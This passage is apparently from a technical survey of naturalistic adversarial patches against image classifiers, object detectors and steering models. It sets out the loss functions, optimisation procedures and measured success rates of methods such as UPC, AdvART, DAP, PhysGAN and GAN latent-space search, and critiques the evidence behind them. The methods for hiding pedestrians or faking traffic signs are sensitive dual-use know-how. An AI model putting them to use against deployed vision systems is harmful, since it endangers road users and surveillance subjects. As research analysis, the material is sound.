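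The content loss compares the maps place by place, which in this example gives 4. AdvCam uses it to compare the altered image with the original photograph in the deeper layers of the network, so that a stained stop sign still looks like a stop sign. Duan and colleagues treat the content loss as optional when the region has no particular content. They also found that the smoothness loss improved the appearance only slightly.

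The adversarial loss lowers the probability of the correct label and, if the attacker wants a specific wrong label, raises the probability of that one. For printed attacks, the optimiser also rotates, resizes and recolours the altered object and places it on random backgrounds. Expectation over transformation averages over these changes, whereas AdvCam's published formula uses the worst case.

Because a larger $\lambda$ weakens the disguise, the attacker raises it from 1,000 to 10,000 in steps of 1,000 and stops as soon as the classifier errs. In a test on 2,000 images, Duan and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ within a fixed region increased the success rate by up to 20%, while enlarging the region from 40 to 120 pixels square increased it by up to 40%.

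Some of the disguises were separate from the target object. A pattern in a price tag made the classifier label a revolver as toilet tissue, and altered posters on a wall made it label a minivan parked in front of them as a traffic light. Such attacks may be much harder against a detector, which examines many parts of the image separately and could still find the minivan.

AdvCam's patterns, printed on paper, included a wood texture that the classifier identified as a street sign and a Pikachu logo that made it label a jersey as an Irish terrier. Duan and colleagues photographed each pattern 20 times from various angles and distances, but they show successful examples and don't report an overall success rate. They optimised the patterns on one VGG-19 classifier and tested them on another that was trained separately, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to other model designs. Online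 raters judged most of the digital images natural.

### Universal Physical Camouflage: a limit on every pixel

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) attacked the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*. Their method, often called UPC, produces patterns that hide any person or any car, rather than a specific one. They optimised the patterns for people on 200 pictures of people.

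UPC uses a hard limit in place of a penalty. After every step, the optimiser moves each pixel back to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the same pixel in a natural image:

$$|P_{i,j} - N_{i,j}| \le \varepsilon$$

If the reference pixel is 0.40 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, a pixel that the attack would push to 0.65 stops at 0.50. Attacks with imperceptible changes use the same kind of limit, but UPC's changes can be visible as long as the original picture, such as a photograph of a dog, remains recognisable. $\varepsilon$ determines how much of the picture is preserved, and Huang and colleagues don't state the value they used.

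The objective attacks both stages of the detector:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{rpn} + \lambda_1 L_{cls} + \lambda_2 L_{reg}\big] + TV(P)$$

The term $L_{rpn}$ targets the first stage, called the region proposal network. It pushes the scores of the candidate boxes towards "background" and shifts and distorts the boxes. The other two terms target the second stage. $L_{cls}$ lowers the score for "person" or raises the score for another class, and $L_{reg}$ spoils the detector's final adjustment of each box's position. The optimiser attacks only the first stage for up to 100 rounds and then both together, because the second stage is easier to fool when fewer good boxes are left.

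Each round also applies two kinds of random change. The first varies the angle, distance and light of the whole image to imitate different shooting conditions. The second crops, shifts and stretches only the pattern to imitate cloth on a moving body.

Huang and colleagues tested the patterns in AttackScenes, a set of 10 indoor and 10 outdoor virtual scenes. Each scene has three levels of lighting and 18 cameras at different heights, angles and distances, for a total of 1,080 images per outfit and pose. Other researchers can repeat the test under identical conditions, which isn't possible with photographs of volunteers. The table shows how often one version of Faster R-CNN still detected the person at a score threshold of 0.5.

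| Patterns on the clothes | Standing | Walking | Sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Natural images, unaltered | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| UPC in three places | 39% | 26% | 70% |
| UPC in seven places | 37% | 23% | 74% |
| UPC in eight places | 7% | 4% | 46% |

The unaltered natural images are a useful control because they show that covering clothes with pictures has almost no effect on its own. But the strongest result requires patterns in eight places, including garments and a mask, which is closer to a costume than a single patch. The attack is weaker on sitting people because their posture hides some of the patterns.

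Modelling the movement of cloth mattered more than attacking both stages. When Huang and colleagues left out the changes to the pattern that model this movement, the detector found the standing person in 66% of images, compared with 7% for the full method. When they attacked only the classifier in the second stage, it found the person in 18%. They also re-created the method of Thys and colleagues, and the same detector found the standing person in 77% of images. That method had no model of cloth, so the comparison doesn't show that natural-looking patterns are stronger. Huang and colleagues show pictures of their own attack without the limit on the pattern's appearance but give no detection rates for it, so we can't tell how much the disguise weakens the attack.

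With real volunteers, Faster R-CNN found the standing person in 17% of photographs. In videos of people walking towards the camera and changing posture, it found them in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. The patterns worked less well in dim light, at long distances, at steep angles and with motion blur. Patterns optimised to hide cars left two real cars correctly detected in 24% of photographs.

Transfer was often much weaker. When a walking virtual figure wore patterns optimised on one version of Faster R-CNN, another version still detected the figure in 78% of images. YOLOv2 detected it in 59% and YOLOv3 in 69%.

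### Making the change look like wear

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, start from a real stop sign and try to make the alterations look like the effects of rain, sunlight, stickers and graffiti. The reference is therefore partly the sign itself and partly a collection of ordinary damage. Their objective is

$$\min_{\delta, M} \; \alpha\|M\delta\| + \beta\|M\| + \gamma\, RPS(M\delta) - L_f(x + M\delta,\, y)$$

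where $x$ is the sign, $y$ its correct class, $\delta$ the change to it, and $L_f$ the detector's error. $M$ is a mask with a value for every pixel, which multiplies the change at that pixel. A value of 0 leaves the sign as it is. The mask starts at 0 on the white letters and border, where changes are easiest to notice, and at 1 on the red background. The optimiser then adjusts the mask and the change together, so it can reduce the change wherever it contributes little.

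The real-world perturbation score, $RPS$, measures how far each changed pixel is from the nearest colour in a set taken from photographs of damaged stop signs:

$$RPS(\delta) = \sum_{p' \in \delta} \min_{p \in P_{real}} \|p' - p\|$$

This works much like the non-printability score, but with the colours of real damage in place of printable colours. Like that score, it evaluates each pixel separately, so a pattern in believable colours scores well even if no sticker or stain would have that shape.

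Xue and colleagues printed three such signs and photographed each from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors. An attack succeeded if the detector found no stop sign or called it something else. The two signs optimised against Faster R-CNN succeeded in 73% and 58% of positions indoors, and 60% and 80% outdoors. The sign for YOLOv2 succeeded in 71% indoors and 82% outdoors. An unaltered printed sign was detected correctly every time. The sign with the smallest changes did much worse indoors, probably because the camera did not capture them in the dimmer light. The tiny changes made by Sharif and colleagues were similarly lost when printed and scanned.

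The group also printed signs from two earlier attacks. The stronger one succeeded in 80% of positions indoors and 93% outdoors, but its changes were about twice as large, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. Xue and colleagues used this number to measure naturalness and asked no human raters. But Sharif and colleagues' ratings showed that a smaller change does not necessarily look more ordinary.

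Transfer depended heavily on the target detector. The sign made for YOLOv2 succeeded against one small detector in 78% of positions indoors, slightly more often than against YOLOv2 itself, but in at most 9% of positions against two versions of Faster R-CNN.

Tan and colleagues' Legitimate Adversarial Patches (2021) also start from an input image. According to the survey by Guesmi and colleagues, the method trains in two stages and combines the image with an initial patch to produce the final patch. Detectors usually resize a picture to a square before processing it, which distorts any patch in it and can weaken the attack, so the method scales the patch along with the target images during training.

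### AdvART and DAP: a picture as the target

Two methods from 2023 use the reference picture most directly. Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, minimise

$$L = L_{det} + 8\,L_{sim}^2 + 0.5\,TV(P)$$

where $L_{det}$ is the highest product of objectness and "person" score in each image, averaged over the images, and $L_{sim}$ measures how much the patch differs from a chosen artwork. Guesmi's group also produced *DAP* (2023), short for dynamic adversarial patch, which mostly uses a picture of a dog. It starts from random pixels and minimises

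$$L = L_{det} + 4\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}|P_{i,j} - N_{i,j}|\Big)^2 + 0.5\,TV(P)$$

Both methods square the similarity term so that the patch doesn't settle on the reference before the attack has taken effect. Squaring keeps the penalty for small differences low. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, pixels that differ from the picture by 0.1 on average add 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 to DAP's objective, while an average difference of 0.3 adds 0.36. An average difference of 0.5 adds 1, which is the most the attack could lower the detection loss, since that loss is an average of products of two probabilities.

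AdvART tests two versions of $L_{sim}$: the mean squared difference between patch and picture, and the negative of their cosine similarity. The second treats the two images as lists of numbers and equals −1 when one is an exact multiple of the other. Guesmi and colleagues preferred the cosine version. It reduced YOLOv4-tiny's AP to 8.81%, compared with 14% for the squared difference, and kept the patch closer to the artwork (0.95 against 0.88 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical).

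The cosine formula as printed can't be exactly what they ran. Squaring −1 gives 1, the largest possible value, so minimising the squared term would push the patch away from the artwork. The published patches resemble their references, so the code presumably handled the sign differently.

### How they compare with a GAN patch

Both papers' main baseline is the patch that Hu and colleagues found by searching a GAN's latent space. The table gives the AP on the INRIA pedestrian photographs with each patch applied, compared with 100% without a patch.

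| Detector | AdvART | DAP | GAN patch | Conspicuous patch (Thys and colleagues' method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20.8% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 15.8% | 32.6% | 34.9% | 22.5% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 34.9% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 17.7% | 24.7% | 22.6% | 12.9% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.8% | 17.0% | 8.7% | 3.3% |

The GAN patch is stronger than AdvART on three of the five detectors, though only slightly on YOLOv4-tiny, and it is also stronger than DAP on three. Guesmi's group measured its own patches. The figures for the other two methods are identical to two decimal places in both papers and probably come from Hu and colleagues' article.

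The test conditions also differed. Guesmi and colleagues point out that the GAN patch's figures come from training and testing without random transformations, while AdvART trained with them, which usually makes a patch weaker in digital tests. DAP, by contrast, had the advantage of a larger patch. Its 6.5% on YOLOv3-tiny is for a patch with a scale of 0.6 relative to the person's box. At 0.5, which *DAP* gives as the equivalent of Hu and colleagues' size, AP is 15.4%, and the GAN patch is stronger. AdvART also appears to beat the conspicuous patch on YOLOv3. Adding a constraint shouldn't improve a patch if everything else is equal, so the set-ups probably differed there too.

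In the same comparison, Universal Physical Camouflage did far worse than the other methods against all five detectors. Guesmi and colleagues surveyed 20 people, who gave it a low score for naturalness and gave AdvART the highest.

When AdvART's patches were tested on detectors they were not optimised on, AP ranged from 27% to 66%. At the upper end, a patch was no more effective than a plain grey patch in Hu and colleagues' tests.

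### Do pixels give more freedom than a latent space?

Guesmi's group argues that a GAN can only produce the kind of pictures it was trained to make, and that few of those will fool a detector from many angles, in changing light and on creased cloth. Direct optimisation can produce any pattern, and it lets the attacker choose any picture without finding or training a GAN for it. The AdvART paper shows several runs of the GAN method that ended in unrealistic images.

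The main evidence is an experiment in *DAP*, which ran its own version of the GAN method against YOLOv3, adding more random changes each time. AP was 47.6% without any changes, 50.4% with noise and rotation, and 52.1% with simulated creases as well, so the attack weakened by only 4.5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues' published patch left AP at 34.9%, which is 12.7 points lower than *DAP*'s version achieved without any changes. That gap is larger than the effect being measured, so *DAP* may not have reproduced the GAN method at full strength.

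Another test compared finished patches on simulated creased clothing. The program simulates a crease by picking a point and a direction, then shifting pixels in that direction, with the largest shifts near the line through that point. Against YOLOv3-tiny, creases raised AP from 10% to 69% for the GAN patch, but only from 6.5% to 15.4% for DAP. Only DAP had trained with creases, so the test shows that training for creases helps, but gives little evidence about whether it is better to optimise pixels or latent vectors. DAP's creased result, 15.44%, is also identical to the figure for the smaller patch, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

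Direct optimisation has a clearer advantage in the printed tests. On a T-shirt, AdvART hid the wearer from YOLOv4-tiny in 72% of pictures, compared with 55% for the GAN patch, although the two were about equally strong digitally. When a person held a printed sheet, DAP succeeded against YOLOv3-tiny in 75% of pictures and the GAN patch in 30%. With the paper crumpled, the rates were 65% and 20%. Each test involved one person, and neither article states the number of pictures.

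The penalty also removes much of the freedom of direct optimisation, and how much remains depends on the picture. With AdvART, patches based on four other artworks left YOLOv4-tiny's AP between 10% and 15%. DAP's results varied more. Against YOLOv3-tiny, a patch based on a bike left AP at 18%, and one based on a cat left it at 43%. An attacker who can use any suitable picture therefore has an easier task than one who needs a particular logo or print.

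### Later variations

Researchers have kept building on the similarity term. *MVPatch* (2023) attacks several detectors at once to improve transfer, and adds a lightweight measure of visual similarity. In *Aesthetic Yet Customizable Adversarial Patches Towards Physical Attacks*, Wei, Yu and colleagues treat the task as image transformation. The attacker supplies a picture, and the method returns a version of it that works as an attack.

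*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) trains a network to make this kind of conversion. One loss keeps the output close to a starting patch pixel by pixel, and a perceptual loss compares their feature maps from a pretrained network, much like AdvCam's content loss. The method uses an image classifier as a stand-in for the target, so its results don't directly show how well it works on detectors.

A patch can also look like one thing to people and another to the detector. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carry a patch meant to make a self-driving car detect a nonexistent stop sign. The researchers wanted people to see the patch as something ordinary and unlike a stop sign, so they added a separately weighted "disguise loss", the Euclidean distance between the patch and a chosen image. Several images, including a mountain scene, gave poor results, so here too the choice of picture affected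 the strength of the attack.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses a looser constraint. Its appearance-consistency loss suppresses fine speckle and is meant to blend the patch with clothing texture. The rest of the objective lowers the detector's confidence, distorts its boxes and disrupts non-maximum suppression. The researchers report high success rates but say the patch could look more natural, and they suggest disguising it as a common pattern in future work.

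## How does searching a GAN's latent space produce a natural-looking patch?

A patch tied to one picture has to stay close to it, even if a slightly different picture would fool the detector much better. A GAN trained to generate dogs can instead produce dogs of many breeds, colours and poses, and the attacker can use whichever one fools the detector best.

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, a workshop paper from 2022, divide GAN attacks into two groups. In one, the attacker trains the generator as part of the attack, as Sharif and colleagues did with their adversarial generative nets for eyeglasses. In the other, the attacker takes a generator that is already trained, leaves its weights alone, and searches for a latent vector whose picture fools the target. In symbols, the choice is between

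$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{GAN}(G, D) + \lambda\, L_{attack}(G) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_z \; L_{attack}(G(z))$$

Solving the problem on the left changes all the generator's weights and requires the discriminator $D$ to keep the pictures believable. The problem on the right involves changing only the latent vector $z$, often little more than a hundred numbers, and relies on what the generator has already learned.

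### Training the generator against its target

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced PS-GAN in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*. Its generator is trained to turn any seed patch into a similar one that suits the surrounding picture and misleads an image classifier. An attention mechanism predicts which part of the picture most influences the classifier, and the patch is placed there. They tested the method on traffic signs and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe a related method, Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches, which passes the patch through a chain of GANs, from coarse to fine, until it resembles a transparent mask over the background.

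A patch fitted to one photograph is of little use on a road, where the view keeps changing. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, therefore made a single roadside advertisement that works throughout a stretch of video. They attacked models that compute a car's steering angle from camera images, and designed the advertisement to make that angle as wrong as possible.

PhysGAN first runs 20 frames of video through the image-processing layers of the steering model itself. The generator turns the resulting features into a sign, and a discriminator compares it with the original sign. The program then pastes the generated sign into every frame, adjusting its perspective, and the steering model processes the altered video. The generator minimises

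$$L_{GAN} + \lambda\,\beta \exp(-\ell/\beta)$$

where $\ell$ is the steering error and $\beta$ controls how quickly the second term flattens out. If $\beta$ is 1, the exponential part is 1 when there is no error, 0.37 at an error of 1 and 0.05 at an error of 3. The attack therefore gains little from making a large error even larger, which leaves more room for realism.

Kong and colleagues printed altered versions of advertisements for the Apple Watch and McDonald's and drove past them at 20 miles per hour. With the original signs, the steering error stayed below 2.2 degrees in every frame. With the altered ones, it grew as the car approached, to 13.6 degrees for Apple and 19.2 for McDonald's. The McDonald's sign had little effect from a distance, with errors below 3 degrees in 12 of the first 13 frames. In digital tests, the largest error was 21.85 degrees. The paper's introduction describes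 the 19.2 and 21.85 degree figures as average errors, but its tables show that they are peaks in single frames.

The printed test favoured the attack, since the researchers had trained the steering model on videos of the same approach to the same sign. Only the researchers themselves judged the altered signs to be indistinguishable from the originals. PhysGAN's discriminator compares each generated sign with the sign it will replace, so the method is closer to matching a reference picture than to searching freely among ordinary-looking ones.

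### How a frozen generator guides the search

An attacker who searches the latent space of an already trained generator doesn't have to train one or risk degrading it. The search uses the same gradients that would optimize a conspicuous patch, but backpropagation continues past the patch's pixels and through the generator to calculate how each number in the latent vector affects those pixels.

Suppose a generator has one latent number, $z$, and outputs two pixels. Raising $z$ by 1 makes the first pixel brighter by 0.1 and the second darker by 0.1. The detector's score falls by 4 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and by 1 per unit in the second. An attacker who could change the pixels directly would brighten both, and brightening each by 0.1 would lower the score by 0.5. If the attacker can only change $z$, raising it by 1 lowers the score by 0.4 through the first pixel but raises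 the score by 0.1 through the second, for a net fall of 0.3. The attacker accepts a darker second pixel because this generator can't brighten both at once. A real generator imposes a huge number of such restrictions, which together make its output look like a dog or a flower.

A GAN's generator produces natural-looking images only from the kind of latent vectors it received in training. Usually each number in those vectors came from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 in which about 95% of values lie between −2 and 2. Training doesn't prepare the generator for a vector full of 20s, so an unconstrained optimiser may find a strong attack there that no longer looks like anything recognisable. Each method needs some way to prevent this.

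### Logos that a detector takes for traffic signs

In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020), Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan used an already trained generator of company logos to attack traffic sign detectors. They wanted to create a logo that would look ordinary to people but that the detector would report as, say, a danger sign, rather than to hide anything from the detector. Such logos could appear on a billboard or another car without arousing much suspicion.

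The objective is $L_0 + \kappa L_1$. The first term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the logo is the chosen type of sign. The second keeps the latent vector close to what the generator received in training:

$$L_1 = \log\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the numbers in the vector and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It equals 0 when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation rises to 2, the penalty is 0.81, and at 3 it is 2.9. Without this term, the logos looked visibly worse. With it, Kotuliak and colleagues thought them as natural as the generator's ordinary output, though they ran no survey. The penalty concerns the vector as a whole, so one extreme number among many ordinary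 ones costs very little.

A run succeeded if the detector's confidence stayed above 90% for five steps in a row within 2,000 steps. This happened in 67% and 76% of runs against two versions of Faster R-CNN, but only 5% against SSD, a faster detector. An attacker with enough time can start again from another random vector after a failed run. Logos made for one version of Faster R-CNN fooled the other in 51% to 64% of cases, and fooled SSD in 17% to 28%.

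The researchers also printed nine logos, each 20 cm square, on an office printer and photographed them from six positions up to 5 metres away. Some logos produced confident false detections at every position, while two ordinary logos produced none. Randomly changing the logos' position, size and brightness during optimisation made them only slightly more robust. The researchers argue that logos already survive printing and photography well because they consist of large, clearly separated areas of colour.

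Making a detector report a traffic sign that isn't there is easier than hiding a person from it, because a logo has to raise the score of only one box, while a patch on a shirt has to lower the score of every box that overlaps the wearer.

### Flowers against classifiers

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues searched a generator of flower images. They chose flowers because people might wear them in their hair, on a hat or on a T-shirt. They first posted the work in November 2021, so it was done at about the same time as the person-hiding patches of Hu and colleagues and did not lead to them.

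The group trained a GAN on unlabelled flower pictures from Google Images, then froze it. They generated a flower from a random latent vector of 128 numbers and placed it in the lower right corner of a photograph, where it wouldn't cover the main object. They then used the classifier's gradient to adjust the vector. They reasoned that even unaltered photographs sometimes cause serious errors in good classifiers, so some of the pictures a GAN can make should do so too.

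A flower found with only 100 photographs misled a classifier on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Doan and colleagues report success rates above 95% even when the classifier had to give every photograph one particular wrong label. These flowers work on any image and almost anywhere in it, whereas PS-GAN's patches depend on the image and cover its important parts. Without the requirement to look natural, the same approach produced strong patches that covered only 2% of the image.

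Those results are for classifiers, which return a single label that a flower in the corner can dominate. A detector scores the person standing in the middle separately, and the flower may not affect that score at all.

### Dogs that hide people

Hu and colleagues presented their patch against person detectors at the ICCV conference in 2021. They mostly used BigGAN, a generator that was trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet and makes an image from a latent vector and a class. They fixed the class to "dog" and searched over the latent vector.

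1. At the start, the program draws a latent vector $z$ of 120 numbers from a standard normal distribution. Later rounds continue from the current vector.
2. BigGAN turns the vector into a picture of a dog, 128 pixels square.
3. The program pastes this picture onto the clothes of the people in eight photographs.
4. The detector processes the photographs. For each one, the program takes the box with the highest product of objectness and "person" probability, and averages these products over the photographs.
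5. To this average it adds total variation, the smoothness term, with a weight of 0.1.
6. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the sum with respect to $z$. The optimiser moves $z$ a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, then clips any number that has gone beyond a limit $\tau$.

In symbols, steps 4 to 6 are

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \big[D_{obj}^{j}\, D_{cls}^{j}\big] + 0.1\, TV(G(z))$$

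$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(z - \eta \nabla L(z),\; -\tau,\; \tau\big)$$

where $D_{obj}^{j}$ and $D_{cls}^{j}$ are the objectness and "person" probability of box $j$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The article prints a plus sign before the gradient, which would make the attack weaker with every step and must be a slip. If $\tau$ were 2, clipping would change the vector (0.5, −2.7, 1.9) to (0.5, −2, 1.9). The program repeats the procedure for up to 1,000 passes through 614 of the INRIA pedestrian photographs.

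### What keeps the dogs looking like dogs?

Hu and colleagues describe the limit $\tau$ as controlling the trade-off between realism and attack strength. Their default of 50 lets each of the latent vector's 120 numbers range from −50 to 50, although a standard normal distribution produces a number beyond 5, in either direction, less than once in a million draws. A typical starting vector has a length of about 11, while the default limit allows a length of up to 548. A tight limit would hold the vector near its usual range, but this one does little to keep the search from reaching unrealistic pictures. The article doesn't explain why the default patches look realistic anyway.

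The fixed class probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic patch. BigGAN receives the class label "dog" with every vector, and Hu and colleagues write that this guarantees a patch of that class. When they added blur or random occlusion to the training, however, the search often became unstable and the patches looked unrealistic, even though the class and, presumably, the limit hadn't changed. Two later groups also used BigGAN with a fixed class, and some of their pictures were highly abstract and one turned completely black.

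Small steps may help more. The optimiser starts from a vector that gives a normal dog, moves each number by about 0.01 at a time, and reduces the step size when progress stalls. If it finds a strong patch nearby, nothing pushes it further. This would explain why the patches usually still look like dogs, but stop doing so when extra requirements make a strong patch harder to find. Small steps don't guarantee a normal dog either. One pass through the photographs takes 77 steps, so a number that kept moving in the same direction could reach 50 after about 65 passes, though the direction probably changes often enough to prevent this.

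How realistic the patch looks also depends on the starting vector, and an attacker can run the search from several random vectors and keep the most convincing dog. So the default patches seem to look realistic because of where the search starts and how soon it succeeds, and the clipping probably contributes very little.

### How well the dogs work, and on which detectors

Hu and colleagues ran the search against each of six detectors, and once against three of them together. They then pasted every patch into 288 INRIA test photographs. The table shows the AP that remains, starting from 100%. A plain grey patch leaves an AP of 62% to 74%.

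| Patch optimised on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.1% | 43.5% | 32.1% | 50.6% | 24.9% | 52.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 56.7% | 34.9% | 41.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 61.8% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 31.6% | 28.8% | 10.0% | 65.1% | 18.6% | 55.1% |
| YOLOv4 | 44.3% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 22.6% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 34.7% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 46.8% | 8.7% | 60.0% |
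| Faster R-CNN | 28.3% | 39.1% | 37.1% | 51.5% | 29.1% | 42.5% |
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together | 49.4% | 35.5% | 25.3% | 51.7% | 18.5% | 61.3% |

The best result is an AP of 8.67%, for the patch optimised and tested on YOLOv4-tiny. Patches transfer fairly well between the two "tiny" detectors, which are smaller, faster versions of the full models. They transfer poorly to YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, where some do hardly better than a grey patch. Optimising on three detectors at once, the usual remedy for poor transfer, didn't help. The combined patch left AP at 61.3% on Faster R-CNN, which was not one of the three, and a grey patch does about the same. On YOLOv2, which was one of the three, the combined patch did far worse than the patch optimised for YOLOv2 alone.

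One result suggests that the search often misses good patches. The patch optimised on YOLOv3-tiny brought the full YOLOv3 down to 28.8%, while the patch optimised on YOLOv3 brought it down to only 34.9%. Both patches presumably came from the same generator and class, so the search against YOLOv3 missed a better dog image elsewhere in the latent space.

Hu and colleagues also tested patches on pictures of people running, walking and dancing from the MPII dataset. On these pictures, YOLOv4-tiny's AP was 0.5% with a patch optimised on INRIA, 7.9% with one optimised on MPII itself, and 6.3% with one optimised on both sets. The researchers attribute the poor result of mixing to differences between the two sets, but they also started each patch from a different vector, which could account for some or all of that result.

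The choice of picture also affects how well the patch works. A bulbul patch optimised against YOLOv2 left the detector with an AP of 23.4%, compared with 12.1% for a dog. On YOLOv3-tiny, a penguin came close to the dog, with an AP of 12.6% compared with the dog's 10.0%, but on YOLOv4-tiny a peacock left an AP of 25.2%, about three times the dog's. The group also tried StyleGAN2, a different generator, trained on anime faces. Its three patches were much weaker than the dog, leaving YOLOv4-tiny with an AP of 34% to 40%.

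Patch size has a very large effect. The next table shows the AP of YOLOv4-tiny for different patch sizes relative to the person. It lists results for everyone in the test photographs, for people whose box covers at most a fifth of the image, and for people whose box covers more.

| Patch scale | Everyone | Smaller in the image | Larger in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.64% | 1.41% | 13.50% |
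| 0.25 | 5.92% | 5.39% | 21.98% |
| 0.20 | 17.27% | 16.91% | 27.59% |
| 0.15 | 36.82% | 36.50% | 44.83% |
| 0.10 | 74.60% | 75.48% | 55.17% |
| 0.05 | 95.04% | 94.82% | 100.00% |

The detector finds almost nobody at a patch scale of 0.3, but AP rises to 74.60% at 0.1, so a small badge or logo of this kind would have very little effect. People who fill more of the image are mostly harder to hide, possibly because the camera captures more detail of their faces, arms and legs.

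### Movement, creases and a printed shirt

The figures so far are for patches that face the camera squarely in both training and testing. To see how much this matters, Hu and colleagues tested patches under various random transformations, both with and without the same transformation in training. All the figures are for YOLOv4-tiny.

| Transformation in the test | AP, not trained with it | AP, trained with it |
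|---|---|---|
| None | 8.67% | – |
| Rotation in the plane of the image | 13.42% | 10.16% |
| Creases | 12.77% | 15.03% |
| Blur | 12.92% | 15.07% |
| Rotation out of the plane | 26.25% | 27.77% |
| Random shifts | 30.15% | 31.63% |
| Random occlusion | 34.92% | 37.25% |
| All together | 63.37% | 60.44% |

Training with a single transformation helped only with rotation in the plane of the image. For the other five, it made the patch slightly weaker. Training with all six together lowered AP by only 3 points, to 60.44%, which is close to the 64.74% measured with a grey patch. Hu and colleagues suggest that the latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that withstands all the transformations at once. But the search could instead be getting stuck. The YOLOv3 result shows that it does miss better patches, and random transformations make every gradient noisier.

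The attack worked better in the printed test. One person wore a T-shirt with the YOLOv4-tiny patch printed at 40 by 30 cm, and another wore an ordinary shirt. They stood side by side about 2 metres from the camera and moved a step back and forth and from side to side. The detector found the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. It found the wearer of the patch in 24% of frames in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, 43% on grass and 44% on a balcony.

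These results are good for a patch that looks like a dog, but the test conditions were easy. The camera was close, the wearer barely moved, and the detector was the one the patch was optimised on. The test didn't include a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog, so it doesn't measure how much of the effect comes from the optimisation. The results with grey patches suggest that covering part of the wearer accounts for only some of the effect.

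### What 48 people thought of the dogs

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys with 24 people each. In the first, participants saw 15 patches in random order and marked those that seemed natural. Three came from the GAN, and the other 12 were conspicuous patches by Thys and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. The second survey mixed six generated patches with six real pictures.

The article reports scores for six of these images. One of Thys and colleagues' patches got 8.3% (two votes out of 24), and one of Wu and colleagues' got 50%. Three generated patches got 62.5%, 66.7% and 75%. In the second survey, a real photograph of a dog got 100% and a generated patch got 62.5%, so nine of 24 people did not accept that patch as natural. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the gap, attribute it to the quality of GANs at the time, and expect better generators to close it.

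Part of the gap could also come from the attack. The survey compared optimised patches with photographs, but a fairer test of the search would have included unoptimised BigGAN images of dogs. If people had called only 65% of those images natural, the search would have barely reduced how natural the patches looked.

### Searching without gradients

The attack by Hu and colleagues is white-box. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) showed that an attacker can search the same kind of latent space using only the detector's outputs. Their method creates slightly different versions of the current latent vector, tries the patch each one produces, and moves towards the versions that worked better.

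More exactly, it draws $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$, scales them by a small number $\sigma$ and adds each to $z$. The generator turns each sum into a patch, and $L_i$ is the loss for that patch, averaged over the photographs. The estimated gradient is then

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\, \epsilon_i$$

With a single latent number, $\sigma = 0.1$ and two trials, adding 0.1 might give a loss of 0.6 and subtracting 0.1 a loss of 0.4. The gradient estimate is then $(0.6 - 0.4)/(2 \times 0.1) = 1$, so raising the number raises the loss, and the search should lower the number. With 120 numbers, each random trial changes all of them at once, and averaging over many trials approximately separates their effects. Lapid and colleagues calculate that a careful estimate would need 240 trials per step, two for each number, but 50 to 110 were enough in their experiments.

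Searching the latent space is practical because it has few dimensions. A patch 256 pixels square has 196,608 colour values, and a hundred random trials reveal very little about which to change. The latent space search still needed up to 110,000 trials. Each trial's loss is averaged over several photographs, so the attack may send even more images than that to the detector. A commercial service might notice or charge for that much traffic. The attacker also needs confidence scores, which some services don't return.

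Lapid and colleagues clipped the latent vector at 10, a tighter limit than 50 but still far outside the usual range. Their generator tended to drift into abstract pictures, so they also ran each patch through an ordinary image classifier and added a loss term that rises if the patch stops resembling its intended class. The dog patches of 2021 had no separate term for realism. They also found that lowering the product of objectness and "person" probability worked better than lowering objectness alone, the opposite of what Thys and colleagues had found for conspicuous patches.

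The table compares the black-box patch with other attacks on INRIA photographs. The best rival is the strongest of the five other black-box methods on each detector. The last two columns show the 2021 GAN search and the conspicuous patch of Thys and colleagues, both white-box attacks that the group ran with the published settings.

| Detector | No attack | Black-box GAN search | Best black-box rival | White-box GAN search | White-box conspicuous patch |
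|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 23.2% | 41.6% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 16.3% | 47.1% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
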